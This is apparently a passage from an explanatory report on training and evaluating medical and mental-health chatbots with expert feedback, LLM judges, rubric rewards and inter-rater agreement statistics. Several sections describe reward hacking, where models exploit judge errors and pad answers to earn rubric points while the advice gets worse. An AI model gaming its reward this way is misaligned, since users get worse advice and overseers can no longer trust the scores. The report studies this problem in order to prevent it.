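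- rating the safety of responses from different models
- giving general guidance and feedback on the company's approach

These contributions match the forms described above fairly closely: ideal answers, critiques, ratings and something like principles. OpenAI also wrote detailed guides to desired and undesired behaviour, which outside experts reviewed. The company says the guides help it teach the model, but it does not say which of the clinicians' contributions entered training, or how. It might have used the ideal responses as examples for SFT or only as reference answers for a test, and the ratings to train a reward model or only to evaluate the finished product.

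The results come from two kinds of test. In the first, psychiatrists and psychologists compared the new GPT-5 with GPT-4o by reviewing more than 1,800 responses. In the second, an automated grader compared the new GPT-5 with the version released in August 2025 by measuring how often their responses complied with OpenAI's guides. The last column below shows the automated scores as a reduction in failures.

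| Area | Experts: fall in undesired answers, against GPT-4o | Automated: compliant answers, against the August GPT-5 | Fall in non-compliant answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms | 39% | 27% → 92% | 89% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 52% | 77% → 91% | 61% |
| Emotional reliance on AI | 42% | 50% → 97% | 94% |

Even after conversion, the figures in the first row can't establish that the improvement was modest by the experts' ratings but huge by the automated grader's. The figures have different starting points, and the August GPT-5 may have handled these conversations worse than GPT-4o did, which would make the later improvement look larger. The grading also differed, since clinicians used their professional judgment and the automated grader applied OpenAI's guides. If OpenAI trained the model on the same guides, the model would naturally score well on them.

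The expert figures also don't show how common bad answers were. A 39% fall would leave 30.5% if GPT-4o had given undesired answers half the time, but about 12% if it had done so one time in five. OpenAI chose the conversations because they were difficult, so none of these figures shows how often ChatGPT fails in ordinary use. Comparing the two kinds of grading would require clinicians and the automated grader to assess the same answers from the same pair of models.

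OpenAI's May 2026 update describes a narrower role for experts. Psychiatrists and psychologists advised on when ChatGPT should keep a short note about earlier signs of danger, how much of the past the note should cover, and how long the model should consider it. In internal tests of long conversations, safe responses improved by 50% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 16% in cases of harm to others. OpenAI again says that experts helped it update the training, but does not say what data they produced.

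OpenAI has been more open about tests. Its *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) presents an open benchmark built with more than 80 licensed mental health experts. The benchmark covers everyday stress, difficult relationships and supporting someone else as well as emergencies, so it comes closer to the daughter's situation. *HealthBench-Psych* (2026) notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta report results on the original HealthBench.

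Researchers have also collected many expert judgments for testing. *CounselBench*, for example, contains 2,000 evaluations by mental health professionals. Outsiders can therefore see much more of how experts test advice than of how developers use expert judgment to train models.

### Can a language model stand in for the expert?

PsyCoPref and OpenAI's automated tests both depend on an LLM judge. This is safer when such judges agree closely with experts, and their agreement varies a great deal by task.

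*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 studies. Where the studies compared LLM judges with human experts, agreement was often moderate to strong, but it differed substantially between tasks. The review also lists familiar faults of LLM judges, which may favour the first answer they read, a longer answer, a fluent but badly reasoned one, or one from a related model. Presenting each pair in both orders helps with the first fault, and controlling answer length helps with the second.

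Language model judges do best on narrow questions. On the original HealthBench, GPT-4.1 checked answers against criteria written by physicians, and The Decoder reports that it agreed with doctors about as often as doctors agreed with each other. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026) cites a study in which five open models judged the safety of medical answers, and their agreement with human annotators ranged from 0.68 to 0.99. The paper also warns that such results do not show whether a judge can assess an open-ended quality such as completeness, which requires noticing what is missing.

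The evidence from broader judgments is worse. Feng and colleagues gave GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 the same pairs of answers that their physicians had seen. Like the physicians, the models generally ranked OpenEvidence first, but they disagreed about the rest. The researchers measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. Gemini's average correlation with the physicians was 0.467, Claude's was 0.267 and GPT-5.5's was −0.200.

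Each ranking contained only four systems, so these numbers are less alarming than they look. Swapping two neighbours in a list of four lowers tau from 1 to 0.67. The physicians found Claude and Gemini almost equally accurate, so a judge could lose a third of a point just for reversing those two. The physicians' ratings also warrant caution. OpenEvidence ran the survey, although outside researchers analysed it, and only 1.2% of the physicians it contacted completed the evaluation.

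GPT-5.5's bias towards its own answers is harder to dismiss. The physicians rated its answers lowest on all five qualities, but GPT-5.5 as a judge strongly favoured them, especially on accuracy and clinical utility. A developer who uses its current model to label data for the next one risks passing on that bias. PsyCoPref does not seem to have had this problem, since GPT-4o usually preferred the trained model's replies to its own.

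Using several judges does not reliably help. The three models' combined verdict had an average correlation of −0.067 with the physicians, worse than Gemini or Claude alone. *AI Consilium* (2026) compared five LLM judges with clinicians and reports a similar result. The best judge reproduced the human ratings on only some of eleven criteria, and combining judges improved agreement only a little. Combining judges removes errors that only one of them makes, but not those that most of them share.

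A judge also needs to be more reliable for training than for testing, because a model in training can learn to exploit the judge's errors, which is known as reward hacking. Zhang and colleagues saw signs of this when they trained on the fixed PsyCoPref pairs, where the win rate first rose and then fell.

*AI Consilium* recommends that developers compare a judge with physicians separately on each criterion. For the daughter's question, a judge might reliably detect whether a reply mentions capacity but be unreliable on whether it gives too little weight to the father's safety. The developer could then automate the first check and keep paying the geriatrician for the second.

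Such a check has to include enough of the rare cases. Only 529 of PsyCoPref's 26,483 messages, or 2%, were about crises and safety, so a random sample of 200 pairs would contain about four of them. If GPT-4o mislabelled a third of crisis pairs, it would still label all four correctly about 20% of the time. Finding no errors in 60 crisis pairs would make an error rate above 5% unlikely. At PsyCoPref's rates, a therapist could check 60 pairs in under four hours, for about $225.

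## Expert-written scoring criteria as a training reward

Language model judges are most reliable on narrow questions, and an expert can write those questions in advance as a rubric, giving each criterion a weight. For the daughter's question, the geriatrician might write this one:

| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| Explains that the choice is her father's if he can understand and weigh the risk | 3 |
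| Suggests a specific way to make living at home safer | 2 |
| Says what should make the family reconsider | 2 |

Many projects now train on rubric scores instead of overall preferences, mainly because experts are scarce. An expert's preference applies only to the two answers compared, but a model in training keeps writing new ones. *Eat Your Precision* (Ryu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) trained a model on 12,519 medical questions, and the model answered each one 16 times in each of three passes through the data, giving 48 answers per question. If the geriatrician compared those answers in pairs, at two minutes a pair, each question would take her 48 minutes and the whole dataset about 10,000 hours. With a rubric, an LLM judge can grade all 48 answers, and any later ones, without her.

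A rubric also records her reasons, which a vote for answer A does not. This one shows that she gives capacity the most weight, so a colleague who thinks the father's safety deserves more can point to the line that should change.

A rubric leaves the judge less to interpret than a general principle such as "support the client's autonomy", because its criteria are written for the specific case. An answer key gives a single right answer, so it suits a question about a maximum dose but not the daughter's question, where two quite different replies could both earn full marks. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out that an answer key is a rubric with one criterion.

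### From criteria to training

The judge reads an answer and marks each criterion as met (1) or not met (0). The reward is the weighted share of criteria met,

$$r(x,y) = \frac{\sum_j w_j\, c_j(x,y)}{\sum_j w_j},$$

where $w_j$ is the weight of criterion $j$ and $c_j(x,y)$ is the judge's mark for answer $y$ to prompt $x$. Rubrics can also cover faults. Some give a fault negative points, while Gunjal and colleagues phrase it as something to avoid, so that an answer earns credit for avoiding it.

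This reward takes the place of the reward model's score. Developers usually train on it with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), in which the model writes a group of answers to the same prompt, often 8 or 16. The program scores them all and calculates each answer's advantage, which is how far its reward lies above or below the group's average, in standard deviations:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

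Here $G$ is the number of answers in the group. Suppose the model writes four replies to the daughter.

| Reply | Capacity (3) | Safer home (2) | When to reconsider (2) | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | met | met | met | 7/7 | +1.41 |
| 2 | met | met | not met | 5/7 | 0 |
| 3 | met | not met | met | 5/7 | 0 |
| 4 | met | not met | not met | 3/7 | −1.41 |

The average reward is 5/7 and the standard deviation is about 0.20. Reply 1 scores 2/7 (about 0.29) above the average, which gives it an advantage of 1.41. Training then makes every word of reply 1 more likely and every word of reply 4 less likely, in small capped steps like those of PPO. PPO normally needs another network to predict how well an answer should score, but GRPO uses the group's average instead.

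Only relative scores count, so a group of poor replies can affect training as strongly as a group of good ones. If none of the four replies mentioned capacity and they scored 4/7, 2/7, 2/7 and 0, their advantages would again be +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. The model would learn to imitate the reply that scored 4/7, even though it missed the most important point.

If all the answers to a prompt score the same, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt. This is a serious problem for rewards that record only success or failure. Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* that if a model succeeds 10% of the time and writes eight answers per prompt, all eight will fail 43% of the time. Partial credit helps because eight imperfect answers rarely have exactly the same faults.

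### HealthBench

The main set of physician-written rubrics is OpenAI's HealthBench, from 2025. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), which presents a Chinese counterpart, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for 5,000 conversations, with a median of 11 per conversation. The physicians had worked in 60 countries. The survey *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) adds that the conversations cover seven themes and that 1,000 of them form a "Hard" subset.

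Most HealthBench criteria apply to a single conversation, but 34 consensus criteria, such as whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly, apply to many. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians on whether answers met these consensus criteria. Usually two physicians judged each case, and in 22.5% of cases they did not all agree. OpenAI's own analysis found 55% to 75% agreement between physicians. A reward built on such criteria therefore looks more certain than the physicians' judgments, because the judge returns a 1 or 0 even where two physicians would disagree.

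Scores also depend on the judge, so published scores are comparable only if the same judge gave them. OpenAI used GPT-4.1 as the judge, while *MeditronFO* (2026), a project on open medical models, used Gemma-4-31B to grade a model that OpenAI had already tested. Gemma's scores were 6.9 points higher than OpenAI's on the full benchmark, 11.6 points higher on the Hard subset and 6.4 points lower on the consensus criteria.

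*InclusionMed* (2026) excluded HealthBench from its tests for comparing current medical models because scores on it no longer separated the models well. It kept the successor, HealthBench Professional, which has 525 cases that each ask for the next reply in a conversation with a clinician. Physicians wrote its rubrics too, and its scoring adjusts for answer length, which matters because models trained on rubrics tend to write far too much.

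### Who writes the criteria?

Writing 12,519 good rubrics would take an expert more than 4,000 hours, even at a guessed 20 minutes each. So models write most of the rubrics used in training, although physicians wrote the best-known ones.

Gunjal and colleagues, at the data company Scale AI, used GPT-4o to write rubrics for about 20,000 medical questions. Given a reference answer to each question, GPT-4o listed 7 to 20 criteria and labelled each one essential, important, optional or pitfall. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO, using GPT-4o-mini as the judge. On HealthBench, their best version scored up to 31% higher, in relative terms, than a model trained on the judge's plain rating from 1 to 10.

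In a smaller experiment, the same team tested whether having humans write the criteria made a difference. They trained models on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts and evaluated them on 1,000 others.

| Training signal | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| SFT on expert answers | 20.4% |
| Judge's rating, with no rubric | 23.9% |
| Judge's rating against a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric, without reference answers | 32.0% |
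| Physician-written rubric | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubric, with reference answers | 35.9% |

Model-written rubrics did as well as the physicians' own only when the model had reference answers to work from. Rubrics written without reference answers were hardly better than a direct comparison with the reference answer. Experts may therefore make better use of their time by writing or approving one good answer and letting a model turn it into criteria, which they can then correct. The paper's main tests are circular in the same way as PsyCoPref's, because GPT-4o-mini was also the grader.

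More recent projects sometimes do without the reference answers. *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026), from the Korean company NAVER, describes a medical model trained partly on 10,000 simulated consultations. Another model, Kimi-K3, wrote a rubric for each consultation using only the conversation. KMed-31B's score on HealthBench Professional rose from 42.0 to 59.2 when it could reason before answering, and its score on the Hard subset of the original HealthBench rose from 23.8 to 51.5. These scores are not adjusted for length. The model had also been trained on 50,000 of Kimi-K3's answers, so the rubrics can't account for all of the improvement.

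Rubric training can also damage medical knowledge. The same report cites an earlier project, ConRub-Med, in which the Hard score rose from 9.5 to 33.2 while the score on a difficult medical exam fell from 22.4 to 17.6. NAVER avoided this by training separate specialist models for exam questions, diagnosis and consultations, and then training one model to match them all.

Bansal and colleagues, at the investment company Vanguard, used experts more sparingly. In their paper for a 2026 finance conference, experts graded about 100 rewritten search queries from 0 to 2 and explained their grades. The team turned these explanations into four criteria: keep the meaning of the question (weight 0.35), keep its names and numbers (0.25), make it more specific (0.25) and write it cleanly (0.15). Before training, they checked that a judge using these criteria ranked the queries as the experts had. Because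 the same criteria applied to every query, they were closer, in this report's terms, to general principles than to a rubric for one question.

Researchers trained a small model to rewrite search queries, using a reward that combined a score on expert-written criteria with a measure of whether the search found the answer. The correct document appeared in the top three results 71.9% of the time without rewriting, 68.0% after training on a simple hit-or-miss reward, and 71.9% with a graded search reward. Adding the expert criteria raised this to about 74%. Rewards differed within only 6.5% of groups under the hit-or-miss reward, compared with about 44% under the combined reward.

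This is a modest but useful result for search. It provides little evidence about financial advice, because the test used general-knowledge questions and the model wrote search queries rather than recommendations. The team also did not compare the experts' criteria with criteria that a model wrote on its own, so the gain may come from having sensible criteria rather than from having experts write them.

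### Credit for things an answer lacks

Rubric training can fail because the judge misapplies the rubric or because the rubric itself rewards the wrong thing.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, separated the two. To study the judge's errors, they trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical rubrics and had three stronger models check the criteria that, according to the judge, the model had newly learned to satisfy. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the checkers unanimously rejected 39% of these judgments early in training and 65% by the end. With a better judge, GPT-OSS-120B, they rejected 15% to 21%, with no upward trend. A better judge is therefore well worth using, though it still makes errors that training can exploit.

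The errors fell into three groups of similar size. In the daughter's case, they might look like this:

- A criterion asks for a medical assessment and a date to review the decision, and the judge accepts the assessment alone.
- A reply says only "respect his wishes", and the judge assumes that it has explained capacity.
- A criterion asks what should make the family reconsider, and the judge accepts a general remark about dementia getting worse.

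In a real example from *MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026), a patient asked how often to have checkups after receiving a stent, and whether this varied by region. The rubric required the model to ask where the patient lived. The model said only that guidelines differ between regions, but the judge marked the criterion as met.

To find out how common this was, they took 1,000 answers that had earned credit for a criterion and had GPT-5.5 delete everything that met it. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit 82.0% of the time, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini 69.8%. When GPT-5.5 deleted only generic remarks and left the required content in place, the rates were 93.1% and 95.0%. Removing the required content therefore lowered the rate by only 11.1 percentage points for GPT-4o-mini and 25.2 for GPT-5.4-mini, compared with removing generic remarks.

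Under GRPO, such an error also affects the other answers in the group. If the judge wrongly credits reply 4 above with both items it lacks, the rewards become 7/7, 5/7, 5/7 and 7/7, and the advantages become +1, −1, −1 and +1. Training then encourages the worst reply and discourages two better ones.

In Fan and Yoon's repair, the judge gives three scores on each criterion: whether the answer satisfies it, whether the required content is present, and whether the available evidence supports it. Only the lowest score counts. Their method also rewrites vague criteria during training, gives more weight to the kinds of criteria the model keeps failing, and tests whether a small model can answer factual questions from the reply alone. Compared with ordinary GRPO, the full method raised accuracy scores on the Hard subset of HealthBench by 2.5 to 3.2 points across three models.

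The evidence checks account for part of this. Removing them lowered the 4-billion-parameter model's score by 1.2 points, and removing the changes to wording and weights lowered it by 3.2. Each result comes from a single training run, and for that model a simpler variant of GRPO scored slightly higher than the full method (13.3 against 13.0). The evidence that the method fixes the problem is therefore weaker than the deletion test's evidence that the problem exists.

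A cheaper precaution is to monitor training with a second, stronger judge. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), which proposes randomly leaving out criteria during training, a stronger judge from another model family grades the model's answers every 20 training steps. If the training judge's scores keep rising while the stronger judge's do not, the developer should stop training.

### Higher scores, worse answers

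A better judge doesn't help if the rubric omits something important. In their medical run with the better judge, Mahmoud and colleagues showed the same three strong models pairs of answers from before and after training. The judging models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when they had the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% when they didn't. On a seven-point scale, the answers gained 1.1 points for completeness after training but lost 0.9 for accuracy, 1.1 for relevance and 2.9 for conciseness.

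One likely reason is that 90.2% of the weight in these rubrics rewarded answers for including particular content, and only 8.6% rewarded them for avoiding faults. The physician-written rubrics in HealthBench are less lopsided but still far from balanced, with 76.1% of the weight on the presence of content and 22.5% on the absence of faults. Listing the facts an answer should mention is easier than listing every way it could mislead or ramble.

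*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes more of the problem to adding up the criteria. It measured coverage, the share of HealthBench's conversation-specific criteria that a medical answer met, and appropriateness, the answer's score on the physicians' consensus criteria, which were not used in training. After a 4-billion-parameter model was trained on a weighted sum, its coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The trained model answered the message "My baby has a fever" with more than 10,000 characters and failed both consensus criteria for the case, one of which required that the referral not be buried in long text.

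When the reward is a weighted sum, easy points can make up for a missed decision. Researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases and recalculated the reward. Naming a specific item, such as a drug or condition, without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9, while a harmless paraphrase changed it by about one point. Adding an unnecessary, risky test did not lower the reward. A model can therefore get a higher reward by leaving out the key advice and naming one more condition.

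On 200 prompts per field, appropriateness fell by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but rose by 16.0 in writing. The reward for naming items explains part of this variation. In medicine, naming items earned about a third as much reward as adding real substance. It earned no detectable reward in writing or science, yet appropriateness still fell in science. The researchers attribute that fall to a different incentive, since in every field the model could gain points by adding correct material nobody had asked for. This was also true in writing, so it remains unclear why writing improved.

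Physicians wrote the criteria, but an LLM judge gave all of these scores. Two other comparisons, which used no rubric, support the medical result. One judge preferred the untrained model in 66% of the pairs it decided, and another preferred it in 94%.

### Repairing the reward

The fix in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* changes how the criteria combine. A model sorts them into two to five groups, and an answer earns a group's points only if it meets every criterion in that group. Suppose a reply to the daughter covers home safety and when to reconsider but omits capacity. Under the weighted sum, it scores 4/7. If capacity and home safety form one group, it scores 2/7, because meeting only one of those two criteria earns nothing. The full method, ProRubric, also rewrites each group as a short description and adds a failure clause, such as "fails if it delays urgent care".

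| Medical training of the 4-billion-parameter model | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, with half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Original criteria in groups | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| One overall score from a judge who sees the whole rubric | 36.7 | 34.9 |

Halving the length limit made answers 42% shorter but barely improved them, so length alone did not cause the loss of appropriateness. Grouping the original criteria without rewording them recovered about a third of that loss, which is good evidence that adding up the criterion scores causes some of it. But even with ProRubric, the model scores 17 points lower than it did before training. ProRubric still adds up its group scores, and the model's answers were about three times as long as before training.

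The researchers got better results when they used SFT to train the same model on ready-made answers, each the best of six by rubric score. The model's appropriateness score rose to 66.3, well above the untrained model's, and its HealthBench coverage was about the same as ProRubric's. Part of the improvement may be due to the model that wrote the answers, and the trained model lost 5.7 points on a medical exam. Still, rubrics may be safer for choosing good examples than as a reward to optimize for hundreds of steps.

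Ryu and colleagues' repair, called FORK, penalises padding directly. A judge divides the answer into sentences and decides whether each is both correct and necessary. Each criterion has one unit of credit, which the sentences that address it share equally, so saying the same thing five times earns each sentence very little. Precision, $P$, is the share of sentences that pass both tests, and recall, $R$, is the ordinary rubric score. In the simplest version, the reward is their harmonic mean:

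$$r_{\mathrm{FORK}} = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

Suppose one reply to the daughter meets every criterion, but only 9 of its 30 sentences pass. Its reward is 0.46. A shorter reply that scores 5/7 on the rubric, with 8 of 10 sentences passing, gets 0.75. The reward is the harmonic mean of the rubric score and the fraction of sentences that pass, which stays low if either is low, so covering more criteria can't make up for heavy padding.

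They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical rubrics, and GPT-5.4 compared its answers with the untrained model's without seeing a rubric.

| Reward | Recall | Precision | Wins against the untrained model | Length (untrained = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 22.6% | 46.6% | – | 1.0 |
| Weighted sum | 35.7% | 25.5% | 3.1% | 3.8 |
| Weighted sum plus criteria for accuracy and necessity | 37.6% | 27.6% | 4.3% | 3.5 |
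| FORK | 32.5% | 53.2% | 68.0% | 1.5 |
| Preference between whole answers | 27.5% | 47.5% | 65.4% | 1.5 |

Adding accuracy and necessity to the judge's criteria hardly helped, since two items carry little weight in a long list. FORK's recall was three points lower, but it won most comparisons. On HealthBench prompts, it won 74.1%, against 7.1% for the weighted sum.

The most surprising result is in the last row, where a judge compared each new answer with one from the untrained model and chose the better one overall, considering the rubric, accuracy and necessity together. This reward won nearly as often as FORK, though it covered fewer of the criteria. The single overall score in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* likewise matched ProRubric, and Gunjal and colleagues got their best results when the judge read the whole rubric and gave one rating. A rubric seems to work better as a guide for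 judging the whole answer than as a list of criteria to reward separately. But nobody can then see exactly how the judge weighed one criterion against another, and making that visible was part of the reason for writing a rubric.

### What a list of criteria misses

Some qualities of good advice, such as tone and proportion, are hard to put on a list. A criterion such as "acknowledges how hard this is for her" rewards a stock sentence of sympathy as much as a reply that is kind throughout. Similarly, a reply can meet a criterion for explaining capacity whether it does so in the first line or the twelfth paragraph, but the daughter may never read as far as the twelfth. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* describes an emergency in which the advice to call 911 first appeared after 2,165 characters.

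A good adviser also knows what to leave out. If the daughter is exhausted and asks one question, a complete account of dementia law is poor advice even if every sentence is true. FORK can remove sentences that serve no criterion, but a long rubric will still produce a long answer. The geriatrician could add a criterion penalizing each unnecessary topic, but she would have to think of them all in advance.

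She also can't list a sound answer that she didn't foresee. Suppose a reply suggests that the father choose, while he still can, who will decide for him later. This may be the most useful advice the family could hear, but it meets none of the three criteria and scores 0/7. If any other reply in the group scores above 0, GRPO makes this one less likely.

Developers can update rubrics as new answers appear. In the last stage of its consultation training, NAVER rebuilt each rubric using answers from the current model and several others. Ryu and colleagues tested an earlier method that adds criteria at every training step, and answers from the model trained this way beat the untrained model's only 10.6% of the time. In both methods, models write the new criteria, so an unfamiliar good answer earns credit only if a model identifies it as good.

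Experts can also revise rubrics after reading complete answers. The same difficulty of anticipating good answers arises in MoReBench, a set of moral dilemmas with criteria from philosophers. For the daughter's question, the geriatrician could regularly read a few of the highest- and lowest-scoring replies without looking at the rubric, and say which she would actually send. If she would send a reply that scored 0/7, the rubric needs another criterion.

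## How much experts disagree, and why

A second geriatrician might prefer to send the daughter answer B (arrange the move now), while the first prefers answer A (respect the old man's wish). We can't tell from their votes alone why they differ. One of them may have misread a sentence, or they may disagree about how much risk an old man is entitled to take.

### Four sources of disagreement

In *Data Annotation as Measurement*, Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) reviewed 132 publications on the quality of human labels and interviewed ten researchers who had produced or managed such labels. They trace most problems to mistakes by the rater, gaps in the instructions, gaps in the material, or the rater's own values. Differences in values that reflect a coherent professional or moral outlook are called framework disagreement. A developer could test for each of these sources.

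| Source | How it could split the two geriatricians | Test | Sign that this was the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error or fatigue | One skimmed answer B and missed the word "now" | Re-rating: show her the same pair weeks later | She changes her own choice |
| Vague instructions | Asked for the "safer" reply, one thinks only of falls and the other also of the distress of a forced move | Calibration: agree on what "safer" covers, then rate new pairs | They agree on the new pairs |
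| Missing context | One pictures a man who forgets names, the other a man who leaves the gas on | Added context: describe his condition and the help he has, then ask again | They agree once they picture the same man |
| Framework disagreement | One puts a capable adult's right to take risks first, the other the duty to prevent harm | Interview: ask for her reasons, then use them to predict her next choices | The split survives the other tests, and the reasons predict her choices |

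The prediction matters because people can invent reasons after they choose. If the first geriatrician says the father's capacity decides the case, she should switch to answer B when the description makes clear that he can't understand the risk. If she still picks A, something else is driving her choice.

Calibration can also mislead. Raters may agree after a meeting because the rule is now clear, or because the most senior person spoke first.

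All four sources of disagreement probably affect judgments about dementia. *Research involving subjects with Alzheimer's disease in Italy*, a paper on consent to research, notes that physicians may often disagree about whether someone with mild to moderate dementia is competent to decide. According to *Medical Decision‐Making Capacity in Early‐Stage Alzheimer Patients*, no standard procedure exists, so what counts as capacity varies widely between physicians. In *Evaluation of decision-making capacity in patients with dementia*, Poppe, Elger and colleagues (2020) analyse interviews with physicians about difficult cases and report that many lack training in such assessments. Those physicians could at least talk to the patient, while a rater has only a few lines from the patient's daughter.

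Agreement wouldn't prove the experts right, either. The Italian paper warns that in routine care people too easily assume that someone with dementia can't make decisions. Two geriatricians who shared that assumption would both choose answer B, so their measured agreement would be perfect.

### Measuring agreement

Percentage agreement is the share of items on which two raters give the same label. It is easy to understand, but it includes agreement by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

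$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement, and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if each rater had approved as many answers as they actually did but picked them at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level. If each rater approves a share $q$ of the answers, then $p_e = q^2 + (1-q)^2$.

Suppose two experts each judge 100 replies and agree on 74 of them. What that is worth depends on how many replies they approve.

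| Each expert approves | Both approve | Both reject | They differ | Expected by chance | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 37 | 37 | 26 | 50% | 0.48 |
| 70 | 57 | 17 | 26 | 58% | 0.38 |
| 85 | 72 | 2 | 26 | 74.5% | −0.02 |

In the last row, the experts agree mainly because both approve nearly everything. Each rejects 15 replies, but they both reject only two of the same replies, about as many as expected by chance. A developer would learn almost nothing from their agreement about which replies were bad.

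In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), physicians judged whether five models' answers were correct. They agreed most often, 89.1% of the time, about a small model that was right in only 13.6% of cases, and kappa was 0.62. They agreed less often about a larger model, 82.9% of the time, but kappa was higher, at 0.66. A few slips can lower kappa sharply when one label is rare, so it is best to report it with the raw agreement and the share of approvals.

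For scores on a scale, researchers often use the intraclass correlation (ICC). In the version that matters most here, it is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the answers:

$$\mathrm{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{answers}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{answers}} + \sigma^2_{\text{raters}} + \sigma^2_{\text{rest}}}.$$

$\sigma^2_{\text{raters}}$ is the variation from some raters being stricter than others, and $\sigma^2_{\text{rest}}$ is everything else, including accidental errors. By a common convention, values below 0.40 are poor and values of 0.75 or more are excellent.

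Many papers instead give the ICC for the average of all their raters, which is always higher when the single-rater figure is positive. With $k$ raters it is

$$\mathrm{ICC}_k = \frac{k \cdot \mathrm{ICC}}{1 + (k-1)\,\mathrm{ICC}}.$$

In *Performance Evaluation of Open-Source Large Language Models for Assisting Pathology Report Writing* (2026), five pathologists scored explanations written by language models. The intraclass correlation (ICC) for a single pathologist's scores was at best 0.138. It rose to 0.444 for the average of all five, because of the averaging and not because the pathologists agreed more closely. The higher figure is the right one if the developer will train on averaged scores, but it doesn't measure how much individual experts agree.

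Krippendorff's alpha compares the disagreement that researchers observe with the disagreement they would expect if they shuffled all the scores and dealt them out at random:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_{\text{observed}}}{D_{\text{expected}}}.$$

Krippendorff's alpha works with any number of raters and can treat a gap between 2 and 3 as less serious than a gap between 2 and 5. A common rule is not to rely on data with an alpha below 0.67. Alpha can also fall below zero, which doesn't necessarily mean that experts ranked the replies in opposite orders. If one expert gave every reply a 2 and another gave every reply a 4, alpha would be about −1, even though neither ranked any reply above another. Alpha is negative here because shuffling the scores would often pair two equal ones, while these experts never gave a reply the same score.

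### Three psychiatrists and 360 answers

The most detailed study of expert disagreement about chatbot advice is *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, by Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026). They wrote 90 messages from imaginary users with problems such as depression, psychosis, addiction and ADHD, varying how severe the problem was and how directly the user described it. GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 each answered all 90.

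After a 90-minute calibration session, three certified psychiatrists each scored all 360 answers on eight factors, from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), for a total of 8,640 scores. They did not know which model had written each answer.

| Factor | ICC for one rater | Alpha | Average score from A, B and C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | −0.203 | 3.82, 3.54, 2.13 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | −0.014 | 4.33, 3.96, 4.78 |
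| Severity of harm | 0.186 | −0.001 | 4.32, 3.94, 4.73 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.067 | 4.28, 3.78, 3.79 |
| Empathy | 0.204 | −0.024 | 4.19, 3.65, 2.94 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 0.062 | 4.42, 3.76, 3.69 |
| Practical next steps | 0.274 | 0.131 | 4.20, 3.73, 3.51 |
| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.209 | 3.94, 3.72, 3.54 |

The intraclass correlation coefficients (ICCs), which measure how consistently the three psychiatrists scored the same answers, were all poor. Across all factors together, the ICC was 0.269, so only about 27% of the variation in scores reflected differences between the answers. The average of the three psychiatrists' scores had an ICC of only 0.525.

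The experts disagreed most about answers that might reinforce hallucinations, suicidal thoughts or self-harm. For these answers, a score differed from the three experts' mean by an average of 0.60, 0.60 and 0.57 points respectively. The average difference was smallest, at 0.46 points, for answers about ADHD. The gap between suicidal thoughts and ADHD is statistically significant but small for a five-point scale.

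Rater A also gave higher scores than rater C in 52% of comparisons and lower scores in only 15%. Careless scoring would not produce such a lopsided result, so Jafari and colleagues interviewed each psychiatrist for 45 to 60 minutes to find out why the scores differed.

- **Rater A** put safety first and asked whether a response could hurt someone. Answers that avoided active harm generally passed, even if they did little else.
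- **Rater B** cared most about whether the user would go on to seek help. For B, a safe answer could fail by being so cold that the person closed the chat.
- **Rater C** stressed culture and the user's circumstances. Because a chatbot can't know these, C wanted it to state its limits openly.

All three psychiatrists' outlooks would be respectable in a clinic. They disagreed most about boundaries, meaning how clearly the chatbot explained its role. C gave high marks only to answers that explicitly reminded users they were talking to an AI and not a professional. A was satisfied if the answer didn't pose as therapy and suggested professional help. Jafari and colleagues conclude that this is a disagreement about values, which more calibration would not remove, and that an average of the two scores represents neither psychiatrist's standard.

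### Outlook or instructions?

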